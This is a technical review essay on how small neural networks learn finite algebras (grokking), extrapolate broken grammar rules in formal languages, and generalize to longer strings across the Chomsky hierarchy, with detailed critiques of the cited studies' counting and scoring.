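Notsawo and colleagues sampled ten tensors from each of the five remaining categories. They trained networks on 20 to 90 percent of the 2,401 products, in steps of 10 points, with two runs for each tensor and training fraction, for a total of 800 runs. The main results come from a plain three-layer network. They compared the error on held-out products and the training step at which held-out accuracy first reached about 99 percent.

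| Associative | Commutative | Unit | Tensors counted | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 996 | harder |
| yes | yes | no | 1,741 | easiest |
| yes | no | no | 96 | second easiest |
| no | yes | no | 114,912 | harder |
| no | no | no | 5,647,056 | harder |

The three categories marked "harder" were almost indistinguishable. As in earlier work on grokking, networks with little training data only memorized it, and the delay before generalization shrank with more data. Removing the unit seemed to make learning easier, but removing commutativity as well made it somewhat harder again.

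The researchers explain this with representation theory, in which matrices stand in for the elements of an algebra, so that multiplying the matrices mirrors multiplying the elements. In ordinary complex arithmetic, the matrix of a quarter turn can stand for i, since two quarter turns reverse a direction just as i² = −1 reverses a sign. If R_i is the matrix for the i-th basis element, the matrices must satisfy R_i R_j = Σ_k C_ijk R_k. If the algebra has a unit, the unit's matrix must also, by definition, be the identity matrix. This rules out many solutions, so the network has more solutions to find when the algebra has no unit. Commutativity also helps, by reducing the number of equations from four to three.

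This probably does not explain the results. The condition on the unit is part of the mathematical definition, but training does not enforce it. Matrices padded with extra rows and columns of zeros break the condition and still multiply correctly. The networks also learned non-associative algebras about as easily as those with all three laws. The theory suggests that the non-associative ones should be the hardest, because matrix multiplication is associative and so no set of distinct matrices can reproduce a non-associative product.

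### Did the easiest algebras really lack a unit?

The table contains a counting error that bears directly on the surprising result. Once a second basis element is fixed, a two-dimensional algebra with a unit is determined by the unit, which can be any of the 48 non-zero elements, and the square of the second basis element, which can take any of 49 values. So 48 × 49 = 2,352 tensors have a unit, far more than the 996 in the table. The total number of associative tensors, 2,833, is correct, so the missing 1,356 must be among the 1,741 labelled as associative and commutative with no unit. That leaves only 385 without a unit in that group.

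The mistake probably came from looking for units with ordinary arithmetic. Exactly 996 tensors have unit equations that can be solved in ordinary fractions and still give a unit modulo 7. Others have a unit only because the arithmetic wraps around at 7. One example has basis elements x and y with xx = 3x, xy = yx = 5x and yy = 2x + y. Modulo 7, x + y is a unit because (x + y)x = 8x = x and (x + y)y = 7x + y = y. In ordinary arithmetic, this algebra has no unit.

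If the researchers drew ten tensors at random from the 1,741, about eight would have had a unit. The category should then have looked much like the one labelled as having a unit, but it did not. The researchers also report that the patterns persist across all the algebras they sampled. Perhaps most of the sampled tensors did lack a unit, but someone would have to recheck them to be sure.

### Eight tasks under thousands of names

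Correct labels would still not isolate the effect of the unit. The networks receive no coordinates, only an arbitrary symbol with its own trainable vector for each of the 49 elements. Power and colleagues had already pointed out that addition modulo 96 and multiplication of the non-zero numbers modulo 97 are therefore the same task for such a network, because renaming the symbols turns one table into the other. Similarly, choosing a new basis for an algebra changes its tensor but only renames the symbols.

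Up to renaming, the 2,833 associative tensors contain just eight tasks:

| Product of (a, b) and (c, d) | Unit | Commutative | Tensors | Distinct facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (ac − bd, ad + bc), complex numbers | yes | yes | 1,008 | 2,401 |
| (ac, bd) | yes | yes | 1,008 | 2,401 |
| (ac, ad + bc) | yes | yes | 336 | 2,401 |
| (ac, 0) | no | yes | 336 | 49 |
| (0, ac) | no | yes | 48 | 49 |
| (0, 0) | no | yes | 1 | 1 |
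| (ac, ad) | no | no | 48 | 343 |
| (ac, bc) | no | no | 48 | 343 |

The last column counts the distinct facts that remain after merging elements that are interchangeable as factors. When the product is (ac, 0), for example, b and d make no difference, so all seven elements with the same first coordinate can be merged. A training set with 20 percent of the products includes each of the 49 distinct facts for this operation about ten times. For complex multiplication, it includes fewer than half of the distinct facts, although swapping the factors supplies some of the others.

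This column reproduces the reported order of difficulty. The commutative algebras without a unit need at most 49 facts, the non-commutative ones need 343, and the algebras with a unit need all 2,401. Those with a unit need every fact because multiplying the unit by two different elements gives two different answers, so no two elements behave alike. The table also shows that ten tensors are not ten independent tests, since all 96 non-commutative associative tensors belong to two tasks, which are the same except that the factors are swapped.

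The researchers' own results on rank support this reading. They flattened the tensor into a matrix and measured its rank, which here is the number of independent directions the products cover. With a rank of 2, products can cover the whole algebra, while a rank of 1 confines them to multiples of a single element. Networks took longer to generalize as the rank rose. The same was true for the other two flattenings, whose ranks count the independent ways the left or right factor can act. In the commutative algebras without a unit, all three ranks are 1 or 0. In the non-commutative associative algebras, exactly one of the three is 1. In the algebras with a unit, all three are 2.

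This overlap persists in larger commutative algebras. A standard linear algebra argument shows that any finite-dimensional commutative, associative algebra spanned by its products has a unit. Removing the unit while keeping commutativity and associativity therefore always lowers the rank. Similarly, with groups, associativity and cancellation together imply that there is an identity.

Sparsity, the other property Notsawo and colleagues examined, is harder to interpret. They report that learning time rose with s, which they call sparsity, but conclude that sparsity often speeds up learning. These claims are consistent only if s counts the non-zero entries. That count depends on the basis: complex multiplication has four non-zero entries with the basis 1 and i, but five with 1 and 1 + i. The researchers suggest that the network receives raw coordinates and so learns more easily in some bases,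 but their networks receive symbols without coordinates, so sparsity itself cannot affect learning. Any association must come from chance or from sparse tensors belonging more often to algebras that are easier to learn.

Coordinates do matter when a network receives them. In *From Symmetry to Invariance*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) studied multiplication in a field of eight elements, which has 168 possible bases and 56 different multiplication tables, each shared by three bases. They trained on two bases from every set of three and tested on the third, so every table in the test had already appeared in training and only the description of the basis was new. They achieved nearly perfect multiplication on the held-out bases by training a model to predict how one basis in a set turns into the next. A fixed procedure then reduced all three bases to a common form, and part of the transfer came from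 this added step.

### Changing one entry does not remove one law

Notsawo and colleagues also ran an experiment that seems very close to relaxing one assumption at a time. They took the tensor for complex multiplication modulo 7, changed a single entry and trained a network on the result. They measured the grokking delay as the number of steps between reaching 99 percent accuracy on the training products and reaching it on the held-out ones. Some changes made the delay much shorter, and others made it longer.

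Each of the eight entries can take six other values, so there are 48 possible changes, and none of them removes exactly one law:

- The 12 changes to i × i keep all three laws, because 1 is still a unit.
- The 12 changes to 1 × 1 remove associativity and the unit but keep commutativity.
- The 24 changes to 1 × i or i × 1 remove all three.

The researchers' example, replacing i² = −1 with i² = 1, is one of the changes that keep every law. It turns complex multiplication into the task where (a, b) times (c, d) is (ac, bd). Some changes, such as setting i² = 3, leave the task the same and only rename the elements, since the original algebra already contains 2i, whose square is −4, or 3 modulo 7. Any difference in delay between the i² = −1 and i² = 3 versions would be due to chance in the initial weights or the choice of training products. The published histogram pools all the changes, so it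 shows that delays vary but not whether a law explains the variation. Grouping the delays by task would separate the effect of the algebra from this noise.

### What would a fairer comparison need?

Two experiments in the paper go beyond dimension 2. One uses 2 × 2 matrices with entries modulo 3, which form an algebra of dimension 4. The other uses upper triangular 2 × 2 matrices with entries modulo 5, which form an algebra of dimension 3. Both algebras are associative and have a unit but are not commutative, which the appendix proves is impossible below dimension 3. The network generalized after a delay in both cases. The appendix adds many mathematical examples in higher dimensions but no further comparison between categories. The two algebras also differ from those in the main experiments in size and modulus, not only in their laws.

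Algebras of dimension 3 would be enough to fill all eight categories. Modulo 5, each would have 125 elements and 15,625 products, a size the researchers have already handled. The cleanest test of the unit's effect would use non-associative algebras, because they can lack a unit and still have all three ranks at their maximum. It would also have to count each algebra once, however many tensors describe it. If algebras without a unit were still easier to learn under those conditions, the number of distinct facts could not explain the difference.

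### Group concepts inside trained networks

Learning times don't show whether a network uses the laws it could exploit. Kvinge and colleagues looked for signs of particular group concepts in networks trained on a single group. Besides the early agreement on swapped questions, they found that a transformer trained on clock arithmetic with 100 elements had more similar internal activity for g ∗ h and h ∗ g than for other pairs of questions with the same answer. When they left an element out of training, the networks' answers to swapped questions about it agreed more often than the 1 in 100 expected by chance. That agreement did not grow with more training, so whatever the networks had learned about commutativity was fragile.

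The researchers found no comparable sign of the identity, and suggest this is because a network is more likely to pick up a concept that simplifies many questions at once. Commutativity bears on every question in a commutative group, while the identity settles only 199 of the 10,000 questions about a group of 100 elements. In the 49-element algebras, an identity would settle 97 of 2,401 questions, so a network loses little without one, though that alone would not make learning easier.

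The results for subgroups were more mixed. A subgroup is a smaller group inside a larger one, such as the rotations among the symmetries of a polygon. Kvinge and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict from a network's internal activity whether both elements in a question belonged to a given subgroup. The classifiers generally did much better on true subgroups than on random sets of the same size, although the networks' training data didn't mark the subgroups. But the networks learned questions within a subgroup no sooner than other questions, so they may have encoded the subgroups without using that information to answer.

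Notsawo and colleagues ran a related test on complex multiplication modulo 7, measuring how well a formula that is linear in each factor's internal features could predict the features of the product. The fit stayed fairly poor while the network was memorizing, then improved sharply as it began to generalize. This supports the idea that grokking involves forming an internal version of the algebra, but not their specific explanation involving matrices, because the product in every algebra, associative or not, is linear in each factor.

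Networks that answer every question correctly can also differ in the solutions they have learned. Kvinge and colleagues trained transformers on the permutations of five objects. They found traces of the subgroup of even permutations in the transformers that needed more than 100 passes through the data to converge, but not in those that converged after 20 to 50. They suspect that grokking tends to produce cleaner solutions that capture more of the algebra. If they are right, a network that learns an operation quickly may have found a different kind of solution from one that learns it slowly.

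## Does a model keep one grammar rule when another is broken?

When a small network trained on strings that obey two rules is given a prompt that breaks one of them, it often completes the prompt so that the other rule still holds. How often this happens depends on the language, the type of network and the scoring method. The training data don't determine how such a prompt should continue, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean the network made a mistake.

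### A prompt that is already wrong

The language aⁿbⁿ, which consists of ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on, has a counting rule (equal numbers of a's and b's) and an ordering rule (a's before b's). The prompt bbaab breaks the ordering rule, and no continuation can repair it. But adding one a would still satisfy the counting rule, because bbaaba has three of each letter. A model that adds the a shows rule extrapolation.

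*Position* (Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues, 2024) reports this test on aⁿbⁿ with one type of network. *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* (Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues, 2024) extends it to six languages and five architectures.

| Language | Rule tested | Rule the prompt breaks |
|---|---|---|
| b-first strings | the number of a's is even | the string starts with b |
| bⁿa²ᵐ | the number of a's is even | b's come before a's |
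| aⁿbⁿ | equal numbers of a's and b's | a's come before b's |
| Nested brackets | square brackets pair up and nest | round brackets pair up and nest |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | equal numbers of a's, b's and c's | a's come before b's, and b's before c's |
| Crossing brackets | square brackets pair up | round brackets pair up |

In the Chomsky hierarchy, the first two languages are regular, aⁿbⁿ and nested brackets are context-free, and the last two are context-sensitive. Crossing brackets allow strings such as ([)], which nested brackets forbid.

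The linear model is the simplest of the five architectures. The LSTM is a recurrent network that carries a running memory along the string, and the xLSTM is a recent extension of it. Mamba is a newer design that also carries a running summary. The Transformer can look back at every earlier symbol directly. The next table gives the mean percentage of out-of-distribution prompts that each architecture completed in line with the tested rule, with the standard deviation across training runs. "Chance" is the score of a model that picks each symbol, including the end marker, with equal probability.

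| Language | Chance | Linear | LSTM | xLSTM | Mamba | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b-first strings | 50.0 | 50.0 ± 0 | 86.2 ± 14.3 | 67.9 ± 18.3 | 59.1 ± 6.3 | 44.5 ± 46.1 |
| bⁿa²ᵐ | 50.0 | 51.3 ± 4.5 | 100 ± 0 | 100 ± 0 | 95.9 ± 7.6 | 6.7 ± 21.4 |
| aⁿbⁿ | 15.4 | 27.5 ± 0 | 37.6 ± 20.9 | 43.8 ± 25.2 | 29.6 ± 4.3 | 65.7 ± 16.2 |
| Nested brackets | 12.7 | 0 ± 0 | 54.3 ± 28.2 | 68.9 ± 16.4 | 64.4 ± 16.4 | 98.0 ± 9.0 |
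| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | 0.3 | 0 ± 0 | 6.8 ± 3.6 | 11.6 ± 5.8 | 9.9 ± 1.0 | 18.7 ± 8.5 |
| Crossing brackets | 12.7 | 0 ± 0 | 100 ± 0 | 76.7 ± 15.8 | 68.4 ± 15.9 | 98.0 ± 4.5 |

Mészáros and colleagues conclude that no architecture does best on every language. The Transformer scored highest or nearly highest on the context-free and context-sensitive languages but below chance on both regular languages, where the LSTM did best. Ordinary test scores did not reveal these differences. On aⁿbⁿ and aⁿbⁿcⁿ, all the networks except the linear model followed both rules on every ordinary prompt.

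The high scores on brackets are less impressive than they look. Every out-of-distribution bracket prompt starts with a stray closing parenthesis and an open square bracket, followed by six correctly matched symbols. A network that ignores the first symbol is left with an ordinary prompt and only needs to close one bracket. In the aⁿbⁿ prompts, by contrast, the misplaced letters can be anywhere.

### How much does a score above chance prove?

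For aⁿbⁿ, the test prompts are the 256 possible strings of eight a's and b's. Five of them can grow into a valid string, which leaves 251 out-of-distribution prompts. Counting letters shows how far some simple strategies would get on these:

| Strategy | After bbaab | Prompts with equal counts |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at once | stops | 69 of 251 (27.5%) |
| Add b's until the counts match, but never add an a | stops | 158 of 251 (62.9%) |
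| Add whichever letter is short | adds a | 251 of 251 (100%) |

A model that ends every string immediately scores 27.5 percent, because 69 of the prompts already contain four of each letter. The linear model did this. That score is a fairer baseline than chance, and Mamba's 29.6 percent is barely higher, so it is weak evidence that Mamba applied the counting rule at all.

Adding only b's is a natural strategy to learn because only b's can follow a b in the training strings. It fails on the 93 prompts with more b's than a's, including those like bbaab. Reizinger and colleagues trained 20 Transformers on aⁿbⁿ and found that they produced equal numbers of a's and b's on an average of 43.7 percent of prompts. The best run reached 62.9 percent, the same score as adding only b's. The best network may therefore never have solved a prompt like bbaab, but the matching score could be a coincidence,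 because the published results don't separate prompts with too many a's from prompts with too many b's.

The two rules conflict on those 93 prompts, more than a third of the total, which is also a problem for the idea that one rule survives when the other is broken. Each prompt already contains a b, so any a that a network adds to even up the counts comes after a b and breaks the ordering rule again. Mészáros and colleagues don't count this as a violation because they check the order only within the completion. For example, they would accept abbb completed as abbbaa, because the added aa contains no b. On these prompts, a network therefore gets credit only for following the counting rule.

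A similar check makes the low scores on aⁿbⁿcⁿ look less surprising but also less impressive. The reported chance level of 0.3 percent seems about ten times too low, because the same definition of chance gives about 3.3 percent when applied to all 239 out-of-distribution prompts. Adding only c's would solve 29 of these prompts, or 12 percent, and only the Transformer clearly beat that score among the five architectures.

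### Scoring choices that change the picture

Mészáros and colleagues report each network's lowest test loss and highest rule accuracies, apparently from any point in training. If accuracy fluctuates, the highest value overstates how well a network usually follows a rule, and it may come from a different point in training than the lowest loss. For example, a network whose accuracy swung between 10 and 60 percent would be reported at 60 percent. Large fluctuations are possible, since *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) describes language models whose out-of-distribution behaviour swung back and forth between two competing grammatical rules while their ordinary accuracy stayed steady.

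They also count only completions that end before reaching the 300-symbol limit. A network that solved the 158 easier prompts in aⁿbⁿ and never finished the other 93 would therefore score 100 percent. Either choice might help explain why their Transformers averaged 65.7 percent on aⁿbⁿ, higher than the best of Reizinger and colleagues' 20 runs. The networks also differed slightly, with seven layers instead of five.

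Unfinished strings may also explain the Transformer's failure on regular languages. Mészáros and colleagues attribute the failure to parity (whether a number is odd or even), which Transformers are known to have trouble tracking. But a network that couldn't track parity should be right about half the time. To be wrong nearly every time, it would have to track parity and produce the wrong one, or fail to finish its strings.

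The results on ordinary prompts in bⁿa²ᵐ support the same conclusion. The Transformers obeyed the rule that b's come before a's in only 18.2 percent of cases, with a standard deviation of 40.5. Two perfect runs and nine at zero would produce exactly those figures, although the paper says it used five runs, not 11. The prompts already obeyed the rule, and the networks' test loss was nearly as low as the LSTM's, so nine networks are unlikely to have broken the rule every time. They more likely produced no finished strings, and the software recorded a zero. The large spread on b-first strings suggests a similar mixture of good runs and runs near zero. If so, the average of 44.5 percent does not describe a typical Transformer.

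The ranking also depends on the decoding method. The main results use greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable symbol. When the researchers instead sampled symbols from the network's probabilities, the LSTM did best. The ranking was more stable across three learning rates and two training algorithms, as long as the researchers used the best setting for each architecture. Larger Transformers did no better on the regular languages.

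Differences between training runs weaken some of the comparisons further. If each average comes from five runs, the Transformer's lead over the xLSTM is only about one and a half standard errors on aⁿbⁿ and on aⁿbⁿcⁿ. Its lead on nested brackets is much clearer.

### Equal loss, different behaviour

Even perfect training would not determine how a network completes bbaab. Reizinger and colleagues show this using the quantity that training minimizes. Let p(s) be the probability that a training string begins with the prefix s, and let ℓ(s) be the model's average error in predicting the next symbol after s. The expected loss over a whole string is then

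L = Σ p(s) ℓ(s),

summed over all prefixes. The prefix bbaab never occurs in training, so p(bbaab) = 0 and its term disappears whatever the model predicts there. Two models can therefore have the same loss, even with unlimited data, while one always follows bbaab with a and the other always stops. Statisticians call such behaviour non-identifiable, because the data cannot reveal which of the two models is the true one.

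To show that real networks can differ in this way, the researchers trained two more sets of Transformers with an extra loss on out-of-distribution prompts. One set learned from completions that left the counts unequal, and the other from completions that made them equal.

| Training | Test loss | Counts equal |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0215 | 43.7% |
| With unequal completions | 0.0223 | 0% |
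| With equal completions | 0.0199 | 83% |

The losses are close but not identical, so the experiment only approximates the mathematical argument, which holds independently of the experiment. Reizinger and colleagues conclude that the 43.7 percent must come from inductive bias, the tendency of an architecture and training method to favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well.

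The gap between a model's training loss and the minimum possible loss matters more when comparing architectures. The training set for aⁿbⁿ contains each of 128 strings once. Because the strings are equally likely, the total loss per string averages at least ln 128 ≈ 4.85. Dividing by 257 predictions, including the padding after shorter strings, gives a minimum loss of about 0.0189. In Mészáros and colleagues' experiment, the LSTM, xLSTM and Mamba all reached 0.019, while the Transformer averaged 0.022. The Transformer extrapolated best but fitted the training distribution worst of the four, so its advantage may partly reflect incomplete learning, and not only a different bias among solutions that fit the training distribution perfectly.

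Prompts to a large language model rarely have a probability of exactly zero, but a very small probability causes almost the same problem. Reizinger and colleagues prove this for in-context learning, where a model works out a task from examples in its prompt. They start from a model that can do this and swap its two most probable answers whenever the prompt contains n examples in the right format. This changes the expected loss by at most about cⁿ ln 2, where c is a number below 1 that depends on the training distribution. If c were one half, the swap would destroy the ability on prompts with 20 examples but change the loss by less than a millionth.

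Networks can sometimes learn what their training data leave out. In *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, Gray (2026) trained small Transformers to predict patterns generated by the XOR rule and removed one of the rule's entries from all direct supervision. A two-layer network could still recover the missing entry. Training gave indirect evidence about it, however, because a wrong guess caused errors in later predictions that counted toward the loss. Training on aⁿbⁿ gives no such evidence about bbaab.

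### Is the simplest continuation the right one?

Since the data can't determine the right completion, Mészáros and colleagues propose a standard based on simplicity. They adapt Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction that considers every computer program that might have generated the data and gives shorter programs more weight. An explanation's Kolmogorov complexity, K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that implements it. Each explanation starts with a weight of 2^(−K), so each extra bit halves that weight.

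The usual method treats everything observed as one long sequence. Mészáros and colleagues separate training from testing, and they define each explanation pᵢ by its predictions after every possible prefix, including those it would never produce itself. If D is the training data, the predicted probability of the next symbol x after a prompt s is

P(x | s, D) = Σ wᵢ pᵢ(x | s), with wᵢ proportional to 2^(−K(pᵢ)) × pᵢ(D).

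The weights depend on the training data but not on the prompt. If they also depended on the prompt, a prompt that is impossible under an explanation would eliminate that explanation. Sterkenburg (2026) notes in *Solomonoff induction* that, under the usual method, a predictor drops out of the mixture once an event occurs that it gave zero probability.

Nobody can calculate K in general, so the formula is an ideal, not a practical algorithm. Mészáros and colleagues say that it is broadly consistent with rule extrapolation, but they don't work out what it predicts for bbaab, where it may well favour stopping. Once a b has appeared, a program that only adds b's needs only to test whether there are more a's than b's, writing b if there are and stopping if not. A program that adds whichever letter is short needs another instruction for when there are too many b's. The two programs behave identically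 on every training string, so if the extra instruction makes the second program longer, the formula gives more weight to the first, which fails the rule-extrapolation test.

The evidence from training is similarly ambiguous. Mészáros and colleagues tracked the probability that one Transformer gave to every string of eight letters as it learned aⁿbⁿ. The probabilities were roughly even at first, then shifted towards strings with the a's before the b's, and finally concentrated on aaaabbbb, the only one of those strings with equal numbers of a's and b's. They argue that the network learned the ordering rule first because that rule is simpler, as their standard predicts.

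Another explanation is that the ordering rule is easier to learn from the training signal, because it applies at every position after the first b, while the counting rule determines only where the string ends. If networks are biased towards the simpler rule, they should keep the ordering rule when the two conflict, but the test rewards the counting rule. The LSTM also briefly favoured correctly ordered strings but extrapolated less well than the Transformer, so learning the ordering rule first does not guarantee extrapolation.

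More recent work gives some support to the idea that networks favour simplicity. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) cites evidence that large Transformers tend towards low Kolmogorov complexity, and *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that the common practice of keeping a network's weights small already strongly favours short programs. Mészáros and colleagues conjecture that networks trained to approximate their standard would be better at rule extrapolation. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) develops description-length training objectives for Transformers, which could be used to test this conjecture.

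A deeper problem is that program length depends on the programming language. Sterkenburg points out that, for any particular sequence, two universal machines can assign probabilities that differ by an arbitrarily large factor. Further data normally correct the predictions of Solomonoff induction, whichever machine it uses. Sterkenburg argues that this reliability comes from including every candidate, and doubts that the preference for simplicity adds anything. But training data never correct the predictions on a prompt like bbaab, as Mészáros and colleagues acknowledge when they note that the starting weights still matter with unlimited training data. Their standard therefore relies entirely on the preference for simplicity, which is the part of the theory Sterkenburg finds hardest to justify.

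Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, defend a modified version. They agree that data alone never determine the answer for unseen cases. For example, suppose a function on the numbers 0 to 18 sends 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. The obvious guess, x, sends 0 to 0, but x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), taken modulo 19, fits the same three points and sends 0 to 9. They also accept that "simple" has no absolute meaning, and replace simplicity with accessibility, measured by how short a program is for a learner that can use all the information it already has.

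On this view, the best completion can differ between learners. Someone who has read the two rules of aⁿbⁿ already has "equal counts" as a separate idea and can easily apply it to bbaab. A network trained from scratch on the strings is not given the written rules, so reusing whatever procedure it learned for ending a string may be easier.

### Other reasonable completions

The definition of aⁿbⁿ only determines which strings belong to the language. No string that starts with bbaab belongs to it, so the definition gives no reason to prefer bbaaba to bbaab. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge to Meaning as Use* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) discusses a philosophical version of this problem. Saul Kripke imagined someone who had only ever added numbers below 57. Their answers would fit both addition and "quus", which gives the ordinary sum when both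 numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise. Similarly, "the counts are equal" and "the counts are equal if the a's come first" fit the same training strings.

According to Barman and colleagues, Kripke answered that a community's habits of correction make one way of extending a rule right. That helps in some practical cases. For example, a programmer who has typed a stray closing parenthesis still wants an editor to match the square brackets that follow, and would correct an editor that stopped matching them. But strings of a's and b's have no such community of users.

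In a small pilot study, people didn't converge on one answer either. Mészáros and colleagues showed 14 people three strings from aⁿbⁿ and asked them to complete prompts that broke the ordering rule. Their answers made the numbers of a's and b's equal 41.5 percent of the time and kept the added letters in order 62.3 percent of the time. The examples for b-first strings were baba, baa and babbaaa. All three have an even number of a's, but they also all end in a, so a participant could reasonably have inferred a rule that the researchers did not intend.

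A model could also treat the prompt as damaged. *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models* (2026) proposes randomly changing the prefix, during both training and use, and predicting the next symbol from the altered version. If the change turned bbaab into aaaab, the model would add three b's. This completion would be correct for aaaab, a valid prompt close to the original, but would break the counting rule when added to bbaab.

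The most cautious response is to say that the evidence doesn't determine an answer. *SILICA* (Xu and Guan, 2026) introduces a test in which this is sometimes correct. Each problem describes a set of possible miniature languages and gives clues that narrow it to 16. A model should answer a question only if the answer is the same in all 16, and abstain otherwise. In one example, *helu* means "fox" in all 16 languages, but the subject comes first in eight and the verb in the other eight.

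Xu and Guan tested eight smaller models without letting them write out their reasoning. Only four, all from the 2024 Qwen2.5 family, produced enough validly formatted answers to assess. These four answered about as often when the clues left the question open as when the clues settled it. A 235-billion-parameter model did better when it could write out its reasoning, averaging 67 percent across the two kinds of question, but it solved only 11 of 192 complete groups of related questions.

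By this standard, the completion of bbaab is undetermined if the possible rules include both adding only b's and adding whichever letter is short. The verdict therefore depends on which rules are included. Xu and Guan list theirs in the prompt, but a network trained on aⁿbⁿ has no such list. It also has no symbol for abstaining, although it can split its probability between an a and the end marker. Greedy decoding hides this split, so a network that gives the a 49 percent and the end marker 51 percent after bbaab scores the same as one that gives the end marker 100 percent.

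## Do classes of formal language predict where sequence models stop generalizing?

Every training set has a longest string, and a learned strategy may work only up to that length. Researchers relax this limit by testing the model on longer strings that follow the same rules. Success on these strings is called length generalization. The classes of the Chomsky hierarchy predict it fairly well for recurrent networks but poorly for transformers, which fail on some of the simplest languages and succeed on others in much higher classes. A better predictor for transformers is whether a program that can only count and compare could solve the task.

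### A ladder of memory

The Chomsky hierarchy ranks languages by the memory a machine needs to decide whether a string belongs to them. Each class includes all the classes that need less memory.

| Class | Memory | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | a fixed number of states | 0s followed by 1s, as in 00011 |
| Context-free | states and a stack with only the top item visible | palindromes, as in 0110 |
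| Context-sensitive | states and a tape of limited length | a string written twice, as in 011011 |
| Recursively enumerable | states and an unlimited tape | descriptions of programs that eventually halt |

To check that a string is 0s followed by 1s, a machine only has to track whether a 1 has appeared yet. To check a palindrome, it must store the first half, which can be any length. A stack works for this because it returns the newest symbol first, which is the order a palindrome needs. Checking a doubled string requires the oldest symbol first, and that symbol is at the bottom of the stack. A tape solves this problem because the machine can go back to any entry.

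*A Survey of Neural Networks and Formal Languages* (Ackerman and Cybenko, 2020) collects proofs about where networks with limited numerical precision belong in the hierarchy of formal languages. Simple recurrent networks can recognize exactly the regular languages. LSTMs can also count, because the values in their memory can keep growing. Transformers cannot recognize every regular language. These proofs show what a network could do with some setting of its weights, but not whether training would find that setting.

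In *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022) trained 20,910 models on 15 tasks to see what the models would learn. The training strings had at most 40 symbols and the test strings had 41 to 500. The researchers counted a task as solved if the best of ten runs got at least 90 percent of the output symbols right. The table gives the number of tasks each architecture solved.

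| Architecture | Regular (4 tasks) | Context-free (4 tasks) | Context-sensitive (7 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| LSTM | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Recurrent network with a stack | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Recurrent network with a tape | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Transformer | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Adding a stack or a tape to a recurrent network let it generalize on tasks from higher classes of formal language, much as the theory predicts. The transformer didn't fit this pattern. It scored 52 percent on parity, where guessing scores 50, although a machine with two states can solve parity at any length. But it solved a context-sensitive task, sorting numbers drawn from a small set. The LSTM also solved this task, probably because the task requires only counting how often each number occurs.

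Delétang and colleagues suspect that transformers fail because they label each position in a string, and longer strings bring labels the network has never seen. That can't fully explain the failure on parity, because the order of the symbols doesn't matter there and no version of the transformer scored above 52 percent, even without position labels.

### Recognizing strings instead of producing them

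The Chomsky hierarchy classifies languages by the machines that accept or reject their strings, whereas Delétang and colleagues trained networks to turn one string into another. In *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages* (2024), Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues argue that the earlier experiments therefore give evidence about a hierarchy of functions, which theorists understand less well. In string reversal, for example, the inputs and outputs are arbitrary strings made from two letters, which form a regular language, but reversing a string requires a stack.

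Butoi and colleagues trained simple recurrent networks, LSTMs and transformers to accept or reject strings from 18 languages. Again the training strings had at most 40 symbols, and the test strings had up to 500. Even the best of 40 models per architecture was perfect only on regular languages and on Majority, the context-free language of strings with more 1s than 0s. They did not test networks with an added stack or tape, so their results are not evidence for or against the clearest pattern in the earlier study.

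Some rankings changed. On Even Pairs, which only requires comparing the first and last symbols, transformers averaged 99 percent and simple recurrent networks 60 percent. Butoi and colleagues describe this as the opposite of Delétang and colleagues' earlier result, although the best transformer in that study had reached 96.4 percent. When longer strings were available to guide training, the best model of each of the three architectures was perfect on this task.

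In Cycle Navigation, a string lists steps around a ring of five positions and ends with the final position. Recurrent networks had been perfect at producing that position, but none of the three architectures exceeded 93 percent accuracy at recognizing valid strings. The hardest strings had the right format but the wrong final digit. The networks may have learned to check the format without following the steps.

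High scores on context-sensitive languages may have a similar explanation. Marked Copy contains strings such as 001#001, with the same digits on both sides of a marker. Half of the test strings are invalid, and about half of those are valid strings with random edits, usually very few. A single insertion or deletion makes the length even, and an edit that adds or removes a marker leaves the string without exactly one. The remaining edits change a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0. If most edited strings contain one edit, these make up about 4 percent of the test, so a network that checked only for an odd length and a single marker would score about 96 percent. The best recurrent networks scored 95 percent. A finite automaton with a few states can check both properties, so such a score is weak evidence that a network has learned anything beyond a regular language.

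Parity remained hard for transformers under the new method. The best transformer scored 60 percent, compared with 100 percent for both kinds of recurrent network.

### Programs that can only count

A ladder built for transformers should measure difficulty in the operations a transformer performs. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) uses RASP-L, a small programming language in which each line corresponds to at most one transformer layer. RASP-L has no loops and allows only simple operations on positions, such as moving to the next one. Zhou and colleagues conjecture that a transformer will probably generalize to longer inputs if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length and no shorter program fits the training data. This resembles the simplicity standard for rule extrapolation, but the choice of programming language is less arbitrary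 because RASP-L is based on the operations a transformer performs.

Zhou and colleagues found short programs for counting from one number to another, finding the most common symbol, sorting, and copying strings without repeated symbols, and transformers generalized on all four tasks. They found none for addition, parity, or copying strings with repeated symbols, and transformers failed to generalize on all three. On addition and parity, accuracy was no better than chance when the test strings were five symbols longer than the training strings. But not finding short programs for these three tasks doesn't prove that none exist.

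Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, supplied such proofs for a related language, C-RASP. A C-RASP program can count the positions so far that have some property, add or subtract counts, and compare them. It can recognize aⁿbⁿ in three steps:

1. Count the a's and b's so far.
2. Mark every a that has at least one b before it.
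3. Accept the string if there are no marks and the two counts are equal.

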